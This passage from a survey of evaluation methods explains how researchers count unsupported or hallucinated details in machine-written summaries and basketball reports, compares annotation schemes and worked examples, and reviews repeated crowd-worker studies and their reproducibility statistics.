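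In a second round, Maynez and colleagues had annotators check whether the machine summaries were true, using Wikipedia and Google. The researchers assumed that the journalists' sentences were true and left them out. They report that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. Their detailed figures imply that about 6% of the summaries with extrinsic spans were true, ranging from 3.5% for the worst system to 10% for the best, which had started from a pretrained language model. But a summary counted as true only if all three annotators judged everything in it to be true, so a correct date was not counted if the same summary contained a wrong name. The share of true details may therefore well have been higher than these figures.

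Maynez and colleagues conclude that additions are acceptable if they are true and improve the summary. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, go further and count only real-world errors. Their annotators marked anything false in computer-written basketball reports, whether or not the generator had data on it. In one report, the generator wrote that the Phoenix Suns would play their next game away to the Boston Celtics, though it had no data on that game. Thomson and Reiter count no error if this matches the actual schedule.

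Their main reason for checking details against real-world facts is that readers want true reports. They point to inferences that are very likely but not certain. If the data record a home game for the Memphis Grizzlies but not the arena, a generator that places the game in Memphis will nearly always be right, though the league does stage some games elsewhere. Annotators comparing the text strictly with the data would mark this as an error every time. They also argue that using real-world facts is more practical, because annotators who know basketball can use familiar websites and don't have to check whether a fact they already know is in the data. And if two generators have different data, annotators working from the data would need a separate display for each, while the same real-world facts serve for both.

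The objection to checking details against the real world is that it gives a generator credit for lucky guesses. A program that always writes "before a sold-out crowd" invents that detail in every report, but its error count will be low for popular teams and high for the rest. A researcher can't tell whether a change has stopped a generator from inventing details if the count depends on which teams played. Real-world checking also requires public records, which exist for professional basketball but not for most consultations between a doctor and a patient. Even for basketball, Thomson and Reiter needed a "not checkable" label for claims such as what the players were worried about.

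Counting real-world errors is better for judging whether a report is fit to publish, while counting departures from the source is better for judging what the generator does with its input. The two counts would often have been close for systems like those of 2020, because so few of the summaries with additions proved true.

### Vague wording and double readings

Opinions are the easiest of the vague cases to judge. A passage on how Louis XIV enlarged the palace of Versailles does not support the claim that he was "a very good person", and Rashkin and colleagues tell annotators to reject it. Words that summarize figures but have no fixed threshold, such as "diverse", are harder to judge. Bao and colleagues give the example of a university where 23% of students are from minorities and the international students come from 90 countries. They consider it a hallucination for a summary to call the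 student body diverse, because the passage makes no such assessment, but they think the hallucination is reasonable. A match report that calls a score of 98–91 close presents a similar problem.

People can also have precise but different definitions of the same word. In pilot tests by Thomson and Reiter, annotators disagreed about the sentence "The Bucks' frontcourt did most of the damage" because some took "frontcourt" to mean three players and others two. Thomson and Reiter tried a glossary but dropped it because it did not always help. People who thought they knew a word might not look it up.

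Other sentences are grammatically ambiguous. Ding and colleagues cite a summary in which a chemical plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports the sentence if 2007 is the year of the protests, but not if it is the year of the move. An annotator who notices only one reading will have no reason to report doubt about their verdict.

Rashkin and colleagues have annotators decide whether they can understand the generated text before they see the source. Annotators reject "Bradman scored 299", for example, because a reader can't tell what he scored it in. The researchers found it crucial to hide the source at this stage, since annotators who can see it may fill in what the sentence leaves out. A sentence with two clear meanings can still pass this step.

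Such cases are common enough to affect results. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 statements paired with documents, drawn from 14 published test collections. Language models picked out 344 whose official label looked doubtful, and pairs of the researchers then judged these by hand. They found 117 labels wrong (6.7% of the whole set) and 159 statements ambiguous (9.1%). They sorted the ambiguous statements by main cause:

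| Cause of the ambiguity | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or indirect source | The statement uses a full name that the document lacks | 37.7% |
| Wording | A phrase has several meanings | 29.6% |
| Outside knowledge | The reader must know that H₂O is water | 20.1% |
| Numerical precision | 1,000 in place of 1,000.3 | 10.1% |
| Other | | 2.5% |

The 9.1% is a minimum. Seo and colleagues inspected only the statements the models had flagged, and they had already used a model to discard about 42% of the original material as too unclear to verify.

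### Labels for the doubtful cases

Annotators can give doubtful details a separate label instead of forcing every detail into "supported" or "unsupported". Bao and colleagues use three labels for spans that may be hallucinations. "Unwanted" spans contradict the passage or add something that is neither inferable from it nor true. "Benign" spans are clear hallucinations, but world knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports them and a reader would accept or welcome them. "Questionable" spans are those that people may disagree about calling hallucinations.

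Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, applied these labels to 660 summaries, ten for each of 66 passages. The passages were difficult, chosen because automatic detectors disagreed about their summaries, so the rates below are not typical of ordinary use. Each summary takes the label of its worst span.

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | All three labels |
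|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 52.5% | 65.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.3% | 54.1% | 62.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% | 62.3% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.5% | 59.0% | 65.6% |

The choice of rule changes how the models rank. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a lower rate than Gemini 1.5 Flash if only unwanted spans count, but a rate 18 percentage points higher if benign ones count too. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate likewise goes from below GPT-4o's to above it when benign spans are included.

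The labels are hard to apply consistently. Agreement between annotators, measured by alpha, was 0.75 for the "consistent" and "unwanted" labels but fell to 0.58 when "questionable" became a separate category and "benign" was merged with "consistent". Both figures come from a second round, after annotators had discussed their disagreements; in the first round, alpha was sometimes as low as 0.

Ding and colleagues blame the definitions, since "acceptable or welcomed" describes a reader's reaction rather than a relation between texts. They found a summary that said the golfer Camilo Villegas had tied a record with two holes-in-one. According to the source, the record was for five holes-in-one made that day by several players. Although the summary's sentence is wrong, one of its four FaithBench annotators labelled it benign and two labelled it questionable.

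In the VeriGray scheme, the annotator follows a short decision tree for each sentence. The annotator asks whether the sentence states a fact, then whether the document entails or contradicts it, and finally whether outside knowledge would settle the matter. In the definitions, D is the document, s is the sentence, and E is world knowledge, excluding knowledge of the language. The symbol ⊭ means "does not entail", and E ∪ D is the document and world knowledge combined.

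| Class | Definition | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| No-Fact | s states no fact | Not given |
| Explicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, and D has an equivalent for every event, relation and state in s | 61% |
| Implicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, but s is not Explicitly-Supported | 13% |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | About 3% |
| Fabricated | D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s and E ∪ D ⊭ s | 12% |
| Out-Dependent | D ⊭ s, but E ∪ D ⊨ s | 9% |
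| Ambiguous | Different readings of s belong to different classes | Under 1% |

The green jacket sentence is Out-Dependent, and the sentence about the chemical plant is Ambiguous. The definitions assume that D and E never conflict. If they did, anything the document did not support would become Out-Dependent, because in standard logic contradictory premises entail every sentence. Ding and colleagues also relax strict entailment for quotations. The fact that someone said something does not entail that it is true, but they let a summary state it as fact if the document names a clear source for it.

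They applied the scheme to 412 summaries with 2,044 sentences. The documents and some of the summaries came from FaithBench, and newer models, including GPT-5, generated the other summaries. The two annotators, graduate students who had published on trustworthy AI, searched the web for outside knowledge and had to cite a reliable page for every Out-Dependent label. One annotator reviewed the other's labels, and both rechecked every sentence where any of five language models disagreed with them. These checks probably removed many mistakes, but they don't show how often two people working independently would choose the same class.

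About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, meaning Contradicting or Fabricated. Rates ranged from 3% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 32% for the small model Qwen3-8B. But another 16% of GPT-5's sentences were Out-Dependent or Ambiguous, a share that only DeepSeek-V3 matched. If annotators accepted nothing beyond the document, GPT-5's rate would be up to 22%, more than three times the published figure.

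Across all models, 9% of sentences were Out-Dependent and 12% were Fabricated, so outside sources confirmed more than two in five of the sentences that went beyond the document. This is only roughly comparable with the 6% reported by Maynez and colleagues, who judged whole summaries and required three annotators to agree. Still, newer models seem to add true information much more often, so whether annotators check details against the source or against the world matters more than it did in 2020.

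The Out-Dependent class also includes true facts that have no connection to the article, since E alone entails them. A researcher may want to separate these from cases like the green jacket sentence, where outside knowledge connects the summary to something in the article.

### The Adams sentence under each rule

The generator produced the sentence "Adams scored 22 points and took 5 rebounds as the Rivers beat the injury-hit Hawks 98–91 before a sold-out crowd." The table gives Adams 20 points and has nothing on injuries or attendance. Suppose that in fact Adams scored 20, none of the Hawks was injured, and the game was sold out.

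| Rule | 22 points | Injury-hit Hawks | Sold-out crowd | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment by the table alone | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | 3 |
| Maynez and colleagues, true additions allowed | Hallucination | Hallucination | Allowed | 2 |
| Rashkin and colleagues | Not attributable | Not attributable | Not attributable | 1 failed sentence |
| Thomson and Reiter | Error | Error | No error | 2 |
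| Bao and colleagues | Unwanted | Unwanted | Benign | 2, or 3 with benign |
| Ding and colleagues, fact by fact | Contradicting | Fabricated | Out-Dependent | 2, and 1 needing outside knowledge |

Rashkin and colleagues give one verdict on the whole text, so one unsupported detail would count the same as three. Ding and colleagues give one label per sentence. Since a sentence is false if any part of it is false, the 22 points alone make this sentence Contradicting, and the label doesn't reflect the other two details.

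The real-world count also depends on what happened at the game. If the Hawks did have injured players, the count falls from 2 to 1. If the table is also wrong and Adams really scored 22, it falls to 0, while the count against the table stays at 3.

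## Asking annotators for a number per sentence, and repeating the study

The cheapest way to count unsupported details is to show an annotator the source and a sentence and ask for a number, without having them mark words or list facts. Researchers who work on basketball reports have used this method since 2017, usually with crowd workers, who do small paid tasks on online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. In 2023 two laboratories repeated one of these studies with the same sentences and the same form, which provides direct evidence of how much the numbers depend on who does the counting.

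### The task on the screen

*Some lessons learned reproducing human evaluation of a data-to-text system* (González-Corbelle, Alonso-Moral and Bugarín-Diz, 2023) includes the form that workers filled in. The form shows the box score (tables of team and player statistics for one game) and four sentences from one report on that game. For each sentence, workers use two drop-down menus, both running from 0 to 20, to enter the number of correct facts, which the tables support, and the number of incorrect facts, which the tables contradict. Workers also get an example and a guide to reading the tables. A set of four sentences takes about four minutes.

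According to one sentence on the form, the Warriors (46–9) pulled away from the Nuggets (25–30) by outscoring them 42–25 in the last 12 minutes. In *A bad way to measure hallucination*, Reiter finds three errors in this sentence: the score for that period was 25–25, the Warriors did not outscore the Nuggets, and they lost the game rather than pulling away. A worker who looks only for wrong figures would enter 1. Another might count the score and the claim of outscoring as one error and enter 2. Choosing a number from the menu for correct facts is no easier, since the two win–loss records could count as two facts or four.

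Since the form keeps only the numbers, nobody can find out afterwards which errors a worker missed or chose not to count.

### The 2017 counts

Wiseman and colleagues introduced the direct count for basketball reports to check their extraction program. They wanted to know whether people would also find more errors in the systems that the program scored as less precise. Raters on Mechanical Turk judged 20 sentences from each of 20 games, some written by journalists and some by four versions of the neural generator. For each sentence, the rater counted the facts that the tables supported and the facts that the tables contradicted.

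In the table below, "reconstruction" is an extra training task in which the network must recover records of the data table from its own internal state, and the "penalty" is an added term that discourages large differences among its predictions of those records. The contradicted share is the contradicted count divided by the sum of the two counts. The last column gives the share of facts that the extraction program found to disagree with the data table.

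| Text by | Supported per sentence | Contradicted per sentence | Contradicted share | Wrong according to the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 2.04 | 0.70 | 26% | 8% |
| Joint copying | 1.65 | 2.31 | 58% | 52% |
| Joint copying, reconstruction | 2.33 | 1.83 | 44% | 42% |
| Joint copying, reconstruction, penalty | 2.43 | 1.16 | 32% | 39% |
| Conditional copying | 3.05 | 1.48 | 33% | 31% |

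The journalists' sentences had significantly fewer contradictions than those of every system except the one with the penalty. "Significantly" here means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. The system with the penalty also did significantly better than plain joint copying on both counts.

People and the program give similar shares for the four neural systems but very different ones for the journalists, and a professional reporter seems unlikely to get a quarter of the statistics wrong. The gap may arise because journalists include many details that the tables don't contain, such as a knee injury. The raters had no place to record these details, so some raters may have counted them as contradicted. The program ignores them because it extracts only statistics. This explanation is a guess because the raters didn't mark the words they were counting.

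### A count that leaves out added details

In *Data-to-text Generation with Macro Planning*, Puduppully and Lapata (2021) used a direct count to test a generator called Macro. Before writing, Macro plans which players, teams and events each paragraph will cover. They compared its basketball reports with those from journalists, the program that fills in sentence templates, an improved version of the 2017 conditional copying network, and RBF-2020, a newer neural system.

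They used five kinds of report for each of 20 basketball and 20 baseball games. They took four sentences from each report and gave each set of four to three crowd workers, making 600 tasks, which 131 workers completed. Workers had to have completed at least 1,000 earlier tasks, have an approval rate above 98% and be in an English-speaking country, but they didn't need to know anything about either sport.

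The workers had to count supported and contradicting facts and ignore hallucinations, a term Puduppully and Lapata use here only for added details. For the Adams sentence, a worker who followed the instructions would enter 3 supported facts and 1 contradicting fact. The worker would not count the injured Hawks or the sold-out crowd.

| Basketball reports by | Supported per sentence | Contradicted per sentence |
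|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 3.63 | 0.07 |
| Template program | 7.57 | 0.08 |
| Copying network | 3.92 | 0.91 |
| RBF-2020 | 5.08 | 0.67 |
| Macro | 4.00 | 0.27 |

Macro had significantly fewer contradictions than the copying network and RBF-2020, and about as few as the template program and the journalists. Its remaining errors were mostly in numbers. In one report, it gave the Lakers' three-point shooting as 30%, but the table had 24%. Puduppully and Lapata suggest that the network favored a higher figure there and copied the other team's 30%.

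Krippendorff's alpha for both sports combined was 0.44 for supported facts and 0.42 for contradicted ones, well below the conventional minimum of 0.667. The journalists' figure of 0.07 contradictions per sentence is another reason for caution. Wiseman and colleagues' raters had found 0.70 in sentences from the same collection of reports. The two studies used different samples of sentences, but that can hardly explain a tenfold gap.

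*Data-to-text Generation with Variational Sequential Planning* (2022) used the same protocol for SeqPlan, a successor to Macro that plans each paragraph just before writing it. It explains that the supported count should be neither too high nor too low. The template program scores high because it packs every player's statistics into one sentence, which is poor content selection.

SeqPlan also shows how ignoring added details can hide errors. Workers found only 0.17 contradictions per sentence, the fewest of any neural system, but an automatic check found 6.56 wrong names per report, against 4.60 for Macro. Most of them came from announcements of the teams' next games, which the tables do not list, so workers who followed the instructions would not have counted them. Macro's reports usually announced the next game for one team, while SeqPlan's announced it for both and so contained more invented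 details.

### Separate counts for contradictions, additions and omissions

Annotators can also enter a separate number for added details. Wang, Collins and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Faithful Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation through Cycle Training*, a study of how to train generators from few examples. In cycle training, one network turns facts into text and another turns text back into facts. Each in turn learns to recover the original input from the other's output, so the pair can learn from facts and texts that nobody has matched up.

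Their sources are short lists of triples, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Bionico, ingredient, raisin". Two experts read the generated texts and counted three kinds of error:

- A factual error contradicts a triple. The claim that the dessert bionico contains raisins and Mexican pesos has one, because the source lists the peso as Mexico's currency.
- A hallucination error adds something that the source neither states nor implies. One text gives a locomotive's length as 17,068.8 metres when the source has the number without a unit.
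- An information miss is a triple that the text does not try to express. A text that places the German city of Karlsruhe in Israel has tried to express the triple about its country, so this is a factual error and not a miss.

When judging inferences, the experts also accepted a detail missing from the triples if it appeared in a human-written reference text for the same source. For example, they accepted "millimetres" for the locomotive because the reference texts used that unit. This rule is quick to apply and does little harm when the reference texts stay close to their sources. In the basketball data, however, annotators following it would accept an unsupported claim of a sold-out crowd whenever the journalist had mentioned one.

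Longer sources give a generator more chances to make errors, so Wang and colleagues divided each count by the number of input triples. Their combined results below are per 100 triples.

| Training | Contradicted | Added | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 matched examples | 8.05 | 14.84 | 21.39 |
| 100 matched examples and cycle training | 0.49 | 2.57 | 3.36 |
| All matched examples | 2.08 | 11.48 | 8.46 |

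If the experts had counted only contradictions, the generator trained on all the examples would have looked nearly as faithful as the cycle-trained one, with 1.6 more errors per 100 triples. But it also produced 8.9 more added details per 100 triples.

The two experts agreed well when they independently annotated the same 204 texts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 for factual errors, 0.69 for hallucinations and 0.85 for omissions. But they had several advantages over the crowd workers who counted basketball facts. They knew the field, their sources had at most a handful of triples, and they had to mark the wrong words before entering a number. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that crowd workers would do as well if the only change to the form were a third menu.

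### Dividing the count

These studies divide by different things. Let u be the number of unsupported details in a text, S its number of sentences, F the number of facts it states and N the number of facts in its source. Then

count per sentence = u / S

count per generated fact = u / F

count per input fact = u / N

The Adams sentence states six facts, and its source has four: the Rivers' win, the score, Adams's 20 points and his 5 rebounds. So S = 1, F = 6 and N = 4.

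| | Contradicted | Added | All unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Per generated fact | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 | 2/6 ≈ 0.33 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Per input fact | 1/4 = 0.25 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

No fact is omitted, because the sentence does mention Adams's points, though it gets them wrong.

A study that collects only supported and contradicted counts can't calculate the count per generated fact, because the number of added facts is missing. The closest substitute is the contradicted share of the facts counted, here 1/(3 + 1), or 0.25. The choice of divisor matters in the 2017 results. Conditional copying had more contradictions per sentence than the system with the penalty, 1.48 against 1.16, but it also put more facts into each sentence, and the two systems' contradicted shares were nearly the same.

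Wang and colleagues interpret their figures as the probability of an error for each input triple. This works for omissions, since the generator can leave out each triple only once, but not quite for added details, which have no upper limit. If the Adams sentence contained three more inventions, it would have 5/4 added details per input fact, which can't be a probability. Dividing by the input also makes sense only if the text is supposed to convey all of it. A basketball game in RotoWire has about 628 records, and no reporter would mention most of them. Three unsupported details would come to about 0.005 per record, and doubling the size of the table would halve that figure even if the text stayed the same.

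### Two laboratories repeat the count

The repetitions were part of ReproHum, a project in which laboratories rerun published human evaluations to find out which give the same results. Each team worked from material that the original researchers had supplied, and the project did not allow contact with those researchers or between the teams. González-Corbelle and his colleagues ran one repetition at the University of Santiago de Compostela. Watson and Gkatzia ran the other at Edinburgh Napier University and reported it in *Unveiling NLG Human-Evaluation Reproducibility* (2023).

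Both teams repeated the basketball half of the study, with 300 tasks. They used the original sentences, form, worker requirements and program for the statistical analysis. They also kept the original check for careless answers. No sentence contained as many as 20 facts, so if a worker's two numbers for any sentence added up to 20 or more, the team discarded the response, barred the worker from further tasks and gave the set to someone else. The check rejected 59 responses in Santiago and 121 in Edinburgh, but it could not detect workers who chose small numbers at random.

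The means per sentence came out as follows.

| Reports by | Supported: 2021 | Santiago | Edinburgh | Contradicted: 2021 | Santiago | Edinburgh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 3.63 | 3.36 | 4.00 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 1.525 |
| Template program | 7.57 | 6.27 | 6.32 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 1.36 |
| Copying network | 3.92 | 4.42 | 5.10 | 0.91 | 1.95 | 1.90 |
| RBF-2020 | 5.08 | 4.31 | 4.95 | 0.67 | 1.22 | 1.76 |
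| Macro | 4.00 | 4.08 | 4.55 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 1.53 |

The supported counts were roughly the same in all three studies, but the contradicted counts rose for every kind of report. For the journalists' sentences, the contradicted counts were 9 times the original figure in Santiago and 22 times in Edinburgh, although the workers read the same sentences.

The template program's figures are the clearest sign that the new counts are wrong. This program copies its statistics straight from the table. It does invent two fixtures in the last of its eight sentences, where one team always plays the Dallas Mavericks at home and the other plays the Bulls away. Even if every worker had counted both fixtures as contradicted, the average would have risen by only 0.25 per sentence, far short of the 0.90 and 1.36 that the workers reported.

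Agreement between workers fell too. In Santiago, alpha was 0.188 for supported facts and 0.219 for contradicted ones. González-Corbelle and colleagues calculated alpha from each worker's totals for the four sentences. They point out that the original values covered both sports, so the comparison is only approximate. In Edinburgh, alpha was −0.12 for supported facts, slightly worse than chance, and 0.12 for contradicted ones.

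Watson and Gkatzia also tried the task on 17 unpaid colleagues and students. Two people judged each set of sentences, and alpha over both sports rose to 0.65 for supported facts and 0.56 for contradicted ones. They found 0.0625 contradictions per sentence in the journalists' basketball sentences, close to the original 0.07, but this figure comes from one reader reporting one contradiction in 16 judgements (two sets of four sentences, with two readers each). Readers in this small sample reported no contradictions for RBF-2020 and 0.25 per sentence for the template program, which is too little evidence to conclude that RBF-2020 copies numbers more reliably. The agreement figures are more informative than the means, though the academics also judged fewer sets than the crowd.

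### The coefficient of variation

To compare how well different measurements repeat, researchers need a figure that doesn't depend on their units. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of repeated measurements divided by their mean, expressed as a percentage. It is 0 if every repetition gives the same result. With only a few measurements it needs a correction, and the corrected version is written CV*:

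CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × (s/c) / x̄

Here n is the number of measurements, x̄ is their mean and s is their standard deviation. The constant c corrects for small samples tending to understate the spread, and is 0.886 for three measurements.

The journalists' contradicted counts of 0.07, 0.66 and 1.525 have a mean of 0.752 and a standard deviation (s) of 0.732. So s/c is 0.826, and CV* is 100 × 1.083 × 0.826 / 0.752 = 119. Their supported counts of 3.63, 3.36 and 4.00 give a CV* of 10.7.

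*The 2023 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2023) reports these values for every kind of text. Each is computed from three means, one from the original study and one from each of the two crowd repetitions.

| Reports by | CV* of supported count | CV* of contradicted count |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 10.7 | 119.0 |
| Template program | 13.4 | 101.6 |
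| Copying network | 16.2 | 45.2 |
| RBF-2020 | 10.5 | 54.7 |
| Macro | 8.6 | 103.4 |
| Average | 11.9 | 84.8 |

The average for contradicted facts was the worst of any measure in the shared task. The next worst was 41, for the naturalness of synthetic speech, which a mix-up of audio files may have caused. The best was 2.8, for whether summaries of customer-service dialogues avoided repetition.

González-Corbelle and colleagues report different values under the same name, 52.17 for the journalists' counts of supported facts and 175.7 for their counts of contradicted ones. They computed these from the individual scores within their own repetition, so the values partly reflect how the number of facts varies between sentences and don't measure how far the two studies differ. Using the two studies' means would give a CV* of 7.7 for supported facts and 161 for contradicted ones.

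*Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) recommends at least three measurements, since two give a less reliable estimate. For comparison, it gives typical coefficients from biology, which are below 10% for enzyme assays, 20–50% for tests on cells and living animals, and above 300% for measurements of virus concentration. Language research has no established ranges, so there is no agreed threshold above which a count fails.

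The coefficient also exaggerates the contrast between the two counts. Between 2021 and the Edinburgh repetition, the template program's supported count fell by 1.25 and the journalists' contradicted count rose by 1.46. These changes are similar in size, but the first is small relative to a mean of nearly 7 and the second is large relative to a mean below 1. However, a comparison of generators depends on how large a shift is relative to the differences between them. In the original study, the best and worst contradicted counts were only 0.84 apart, so a shift of 1.46 is larger than any difference in that count the study set out to measure.

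### Why the contradicted counts rose

Reiter suspects three problems with the protocol. Annotators may not know what counts as an error, and in the Warriors sentence some may have counted the wrong figure but not the wrong words. Crowd workers may be careless, and some errors take effort to find. Finally, he thinks asking people for a number is less reliable than having them mark errors and counting the marks afterwards. He complains that researchers have copied the protocol from the 2017 study with little thought about whether it works.

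He calls the counts of incorrect facts measurements of hallucination. In summarisation, the word also covers added details, which the instructions told workers not to count. The repetitions are therefore evidence only about counting contradictions. Agreement on added details, such as a sold-out crowd, might be better or worse.

Reiter's comparison with closer annotation, which found 1.58 errors per journalist's story, also needs a correction. The published means are per sentence, since the template program's standard sentence about a player contains eight figures and workers credited it with 7.57 supported facts on average. Reiter treats them as means per four sentences and compares them with roughly 0.5 errors, an estimate that assumes about 12 sentences per story. The right comparison is 1.58/12, or about 0.13 errors per sentence. By this standard the crowd counts are worse than Reiter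 thought, about 5 times too high in Santiago and 12 times in Edinburgh. The original 0.07 and the academics' 0.0625 are about half the expected value, and they should be below it because the closer annotation also counted false additions.

Some evidence supports his suspicion that the instructions were unclear. Some of Watson and Gkatzia's participants said they did not know what qualified as a fact, and many thought the task required some knowledge of the sport. Belz and Thomson add that most facts in these reports are numerical and that people disagree about what a numerical fact is. The labels on the form may have added to the confusion. The instructions define the errors as facts that the tables contradict, but the menu uses the word "incorrect", so a worker who reads about an injury that isn't in the table might well count it as an error. This could have raised the count for journalists,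 who include many details that aren't in the tables. It doesn't explain the template program's count, since that program adds almost nothing.

Carelessness would affect the cleanest texts most. A worker can't enter fewer than zero contradictions, so on a sentence without any, every mistake pushes the average up. Suppose that a share k of the responses is arbitrary and contains r contradictions per sentence on average, while the other workers find the true number t. The mean is then

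(1 − k) t + k r

If we take the 2021 counts as true, k = 0.45 and r = 3.1 come close to all five Edinburgh results. They give 1.43 for the journalists (1.53 in the study), 1.54 for Macro (1.53) and 1.90 for the copying network (1.90). This is only an illustration, since two numbers were chosen to fit five and nobody measured how many responses were arbitrary. Arbitrary answers also don't explain the Santiago results, because they would have narrowed the gap between Macro and the copying network, which instead grew from 0.64 to 1.40. The workers there may have had a broader idea of what a contradiction is.

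Changes on the platform could also have contributed. During the Santiago repetition, an experienced worker wrote to the team that requiring a minimum of 1,000 completed tasks tends to attract poor work, and recommended 10,000. González-Corbelle and colleagues had to keep the original requirement, but they suspect it was effectively stricter in 2021 than in 2023.

Belz and Thomson also give a statistical reason. Contradicted facts are rarer than supported ones, so their average is less stable. They say supported facts outnumber contradicted ones by 20 or 30 to one, but their tables show only two to eight supported facts for each contradicted one in the repetitions. Rarity also can't explain why the count rose for all five kinds of report in both laboratories, since unstable averages should fall about as often as they rise.

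### Ranking systems by the count

Researchers mostly want to know which generator makes fewer errors, so a count can be too high as long as it is too high for every system. Belz and Thomson find that the five contradicted counts from 2021 have a correlation of 0.89 with the Santiago counts and 0.96 with the Edinburgh ones. Raising every count by the same amount does not affect a correlation, so counts that were all exactly 1 higher than the originals would still correlate perfectly with them.

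The neural systems ranked in the same order in all three studies, with Macro best, RBF-2020 second and the copying network worst. If the repetitions had ordered the three at random, the chance of both matching the original would have been 1 in 36. The source of the texts with the fewest contradictions differed between studies. It was the journalists in 2021, Macro in Santiago and the template program in Edinburgh.

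The original study reported four significant differences between Macro and other generators. In both repetitions, all four differences had the same direction, but most were no longer significant.

| Finding in 2021 | Santiago | Edinburgh |
|---|---|---|
| The template program has more supported facts than Macro | Significant | Significant |
| RBF-2020 has more supported facts than Macro | Not significant | Not significant |
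| The copying network has more contradicted facts than Macro | Significant | Not significant |
| RBF-2020 has more contradicted facts than Macro | Not significant | Not significant |

The Edinburgh study alone provides no evidence that Macro contradicts its source less than older systems do, although reducing contradictions was a main reason for building it. Direct counts by crowd workers can apparently distinguish a system with many errors from one with few, though not every time, and they can't reliably distinguish between two good systems.

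The repetitions also test the ranking less strictly than they may seem to. Each system's mean comes from 80 sentences, four from each of 20 games, and both laboratories used those same sentences. They tested whether new workers would give the same verdicts as before. Even if every worker had agreed, the results would not show whether Macro would also beat RBF-2020 on 80 sentences from other games.

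Comparing means from different studies is riskier still. Macro's 0.27 contradictions per sentence in 2021 is lower than any figure in either repetition, including those for journalists. If workers like those in Edinburgh judged a new generator and a researcher compared the result with the 2021 table, the generator would look worse than Macro even if it wrote as accurately as a journalist. The SeqPlan study may have a milder version of this problem. Its basketball means for the five older kinds of report are identical to those of 2021, so apparently only SeqPlan's sentences went to new workers. If so, the difference between SeqPlan's 0.17 and Macro's 0.27 reflects two groups of workers as well as two generators.

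## Marking each error before counting

Annotators can also mark the wrong words, label each mark with a type of error and write a correction. The researcher then counts the marks. Anyone who doubts the total can check the marked words, which was not possible with the unreliable direct counts of basketball facts.

Thomson and Reiter developed a method of this kind for computer-written basketball reports. Their annotators mark real-world errors and sort them into six categories. In the examples below, the Rivers beat the Hawks 98–91, Adams of the Rivers scored 20 points, and Cole of the Hawks scored 15.

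| Category | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Adams scored 22 points | He scored 20 |
| Name | The Hawks won 98–91 | The Rivers won |
| Word | The Rivers lost to the Hawks | They beat the Hawks |
| Context | Adams led the Rivers with 20 points, and Cole added 15 | Cole played for the Hawks |
| Not checkable | The Hawks were worried about Adams | No record could show this |
| Other | The Rivers won the first rebound of the season | The phrase makes no sense |

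Names include places and days of the week. The context category covers statements that are literally true but misleading, so an annotator who only looked up Cole's 15 points would find them supported. "Not checkable" also covers claims that would take too long to check, such as a player's scoring average up to a given date. Thomson and Reiter count uncheckable claims as errors because such claims usually seemed to be wrong in machine-written reports. They had tried finer linguistic categories, such as "incorrect referring expression", but some annotators struggled to understand them.

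### Three annotators for each story

Thomson and Reiter hired annotators on Mechanical Turk. In their first attempts, workers submitted poor annotations or none. They then accepted only workers with Amazon's "Masters" rating and a US bachelor's degree, and required each applicant to find at least 70% of the known errors in a test story. Of 18 applicants, ten made no effort, four tried and failed, and one passed but took no further work. The other three, men aged 30 to 60 who regularly played or watched basketball, marked all the stories.

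Each annotator received US$8 per story for about 25 minutes' work. With Amazon's 20% fee, three annotators cost about US$30 per story. The researchers spent roughly another half-hour on each story.

The researchers spent much of that half-hour merging the three sets of marks into one list by majority. They ignored small differences in the words marked, such as "Boston Celtics" and "the Boston Celtics", and overrode marks that broke the written guidelines. For example, some annotators marked a score such as "30-20" as one error when both numbers were wrong, but the guidelines count it as two. Thomson and Reiter also tried five annotators per text, which cost more but hardly changed the results.

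The 21 stories came from three neural generators and averaged 289 words. The annotators found 418 errors in them, about 20 per story.

| Majority category | Errors | All three agreed | One annotator marked nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 184 | 124 | 42 |
| Name | 105 | 75 | 21 |
| Word | 80 | 29 | 27 |
| Context | 19 | 7 | 9 |
| Not checkable | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Other | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| No majority | 21 | 0 | 14 |

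The annotators disagreed about 181 errors, and in 117 of these one of them had marked nothing. Thomson and Reiter looked at such cases and concluded that most were real errors that the annotator had missed, so a single annotator would have reported too few errors. In most of the remaining disagreements, an annotator marked the error but chose a different category. All three annotators agreed on only 36% of the word errors, compared with 67% of the number errors and 71% of the name errors.

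Fleiss' kappa for the type of error was 0.79, which is good agreement. It measures agreement on how to classify errors rather than on how many there were, so it isn't comparable with the alpha of 0.42 for direct counts of contradicted facts. The researchers tabulated disagreements only after correcting marks that broke the guidelines, so agreement on the raw marks was presumably lower.

### Sentences with more than one possible count

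Suppose that Baker, another Rivers player, had 14 points and 9 rebounds, while Adams had 20 and 5. The generator writes "Baker scored 20 points and took 5 rebounds." An annotator can correct the name to Adams, which makes one error, or correct both numbers, which makes two. Thomson and Reiter tell annotators to choose the reading with the fewest errors. If M is any set of marks whose correction would make the sentence true, and |M| is the number of marks in it, then

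count = min |M|

For the Baker sentence, the count is therefore 1.

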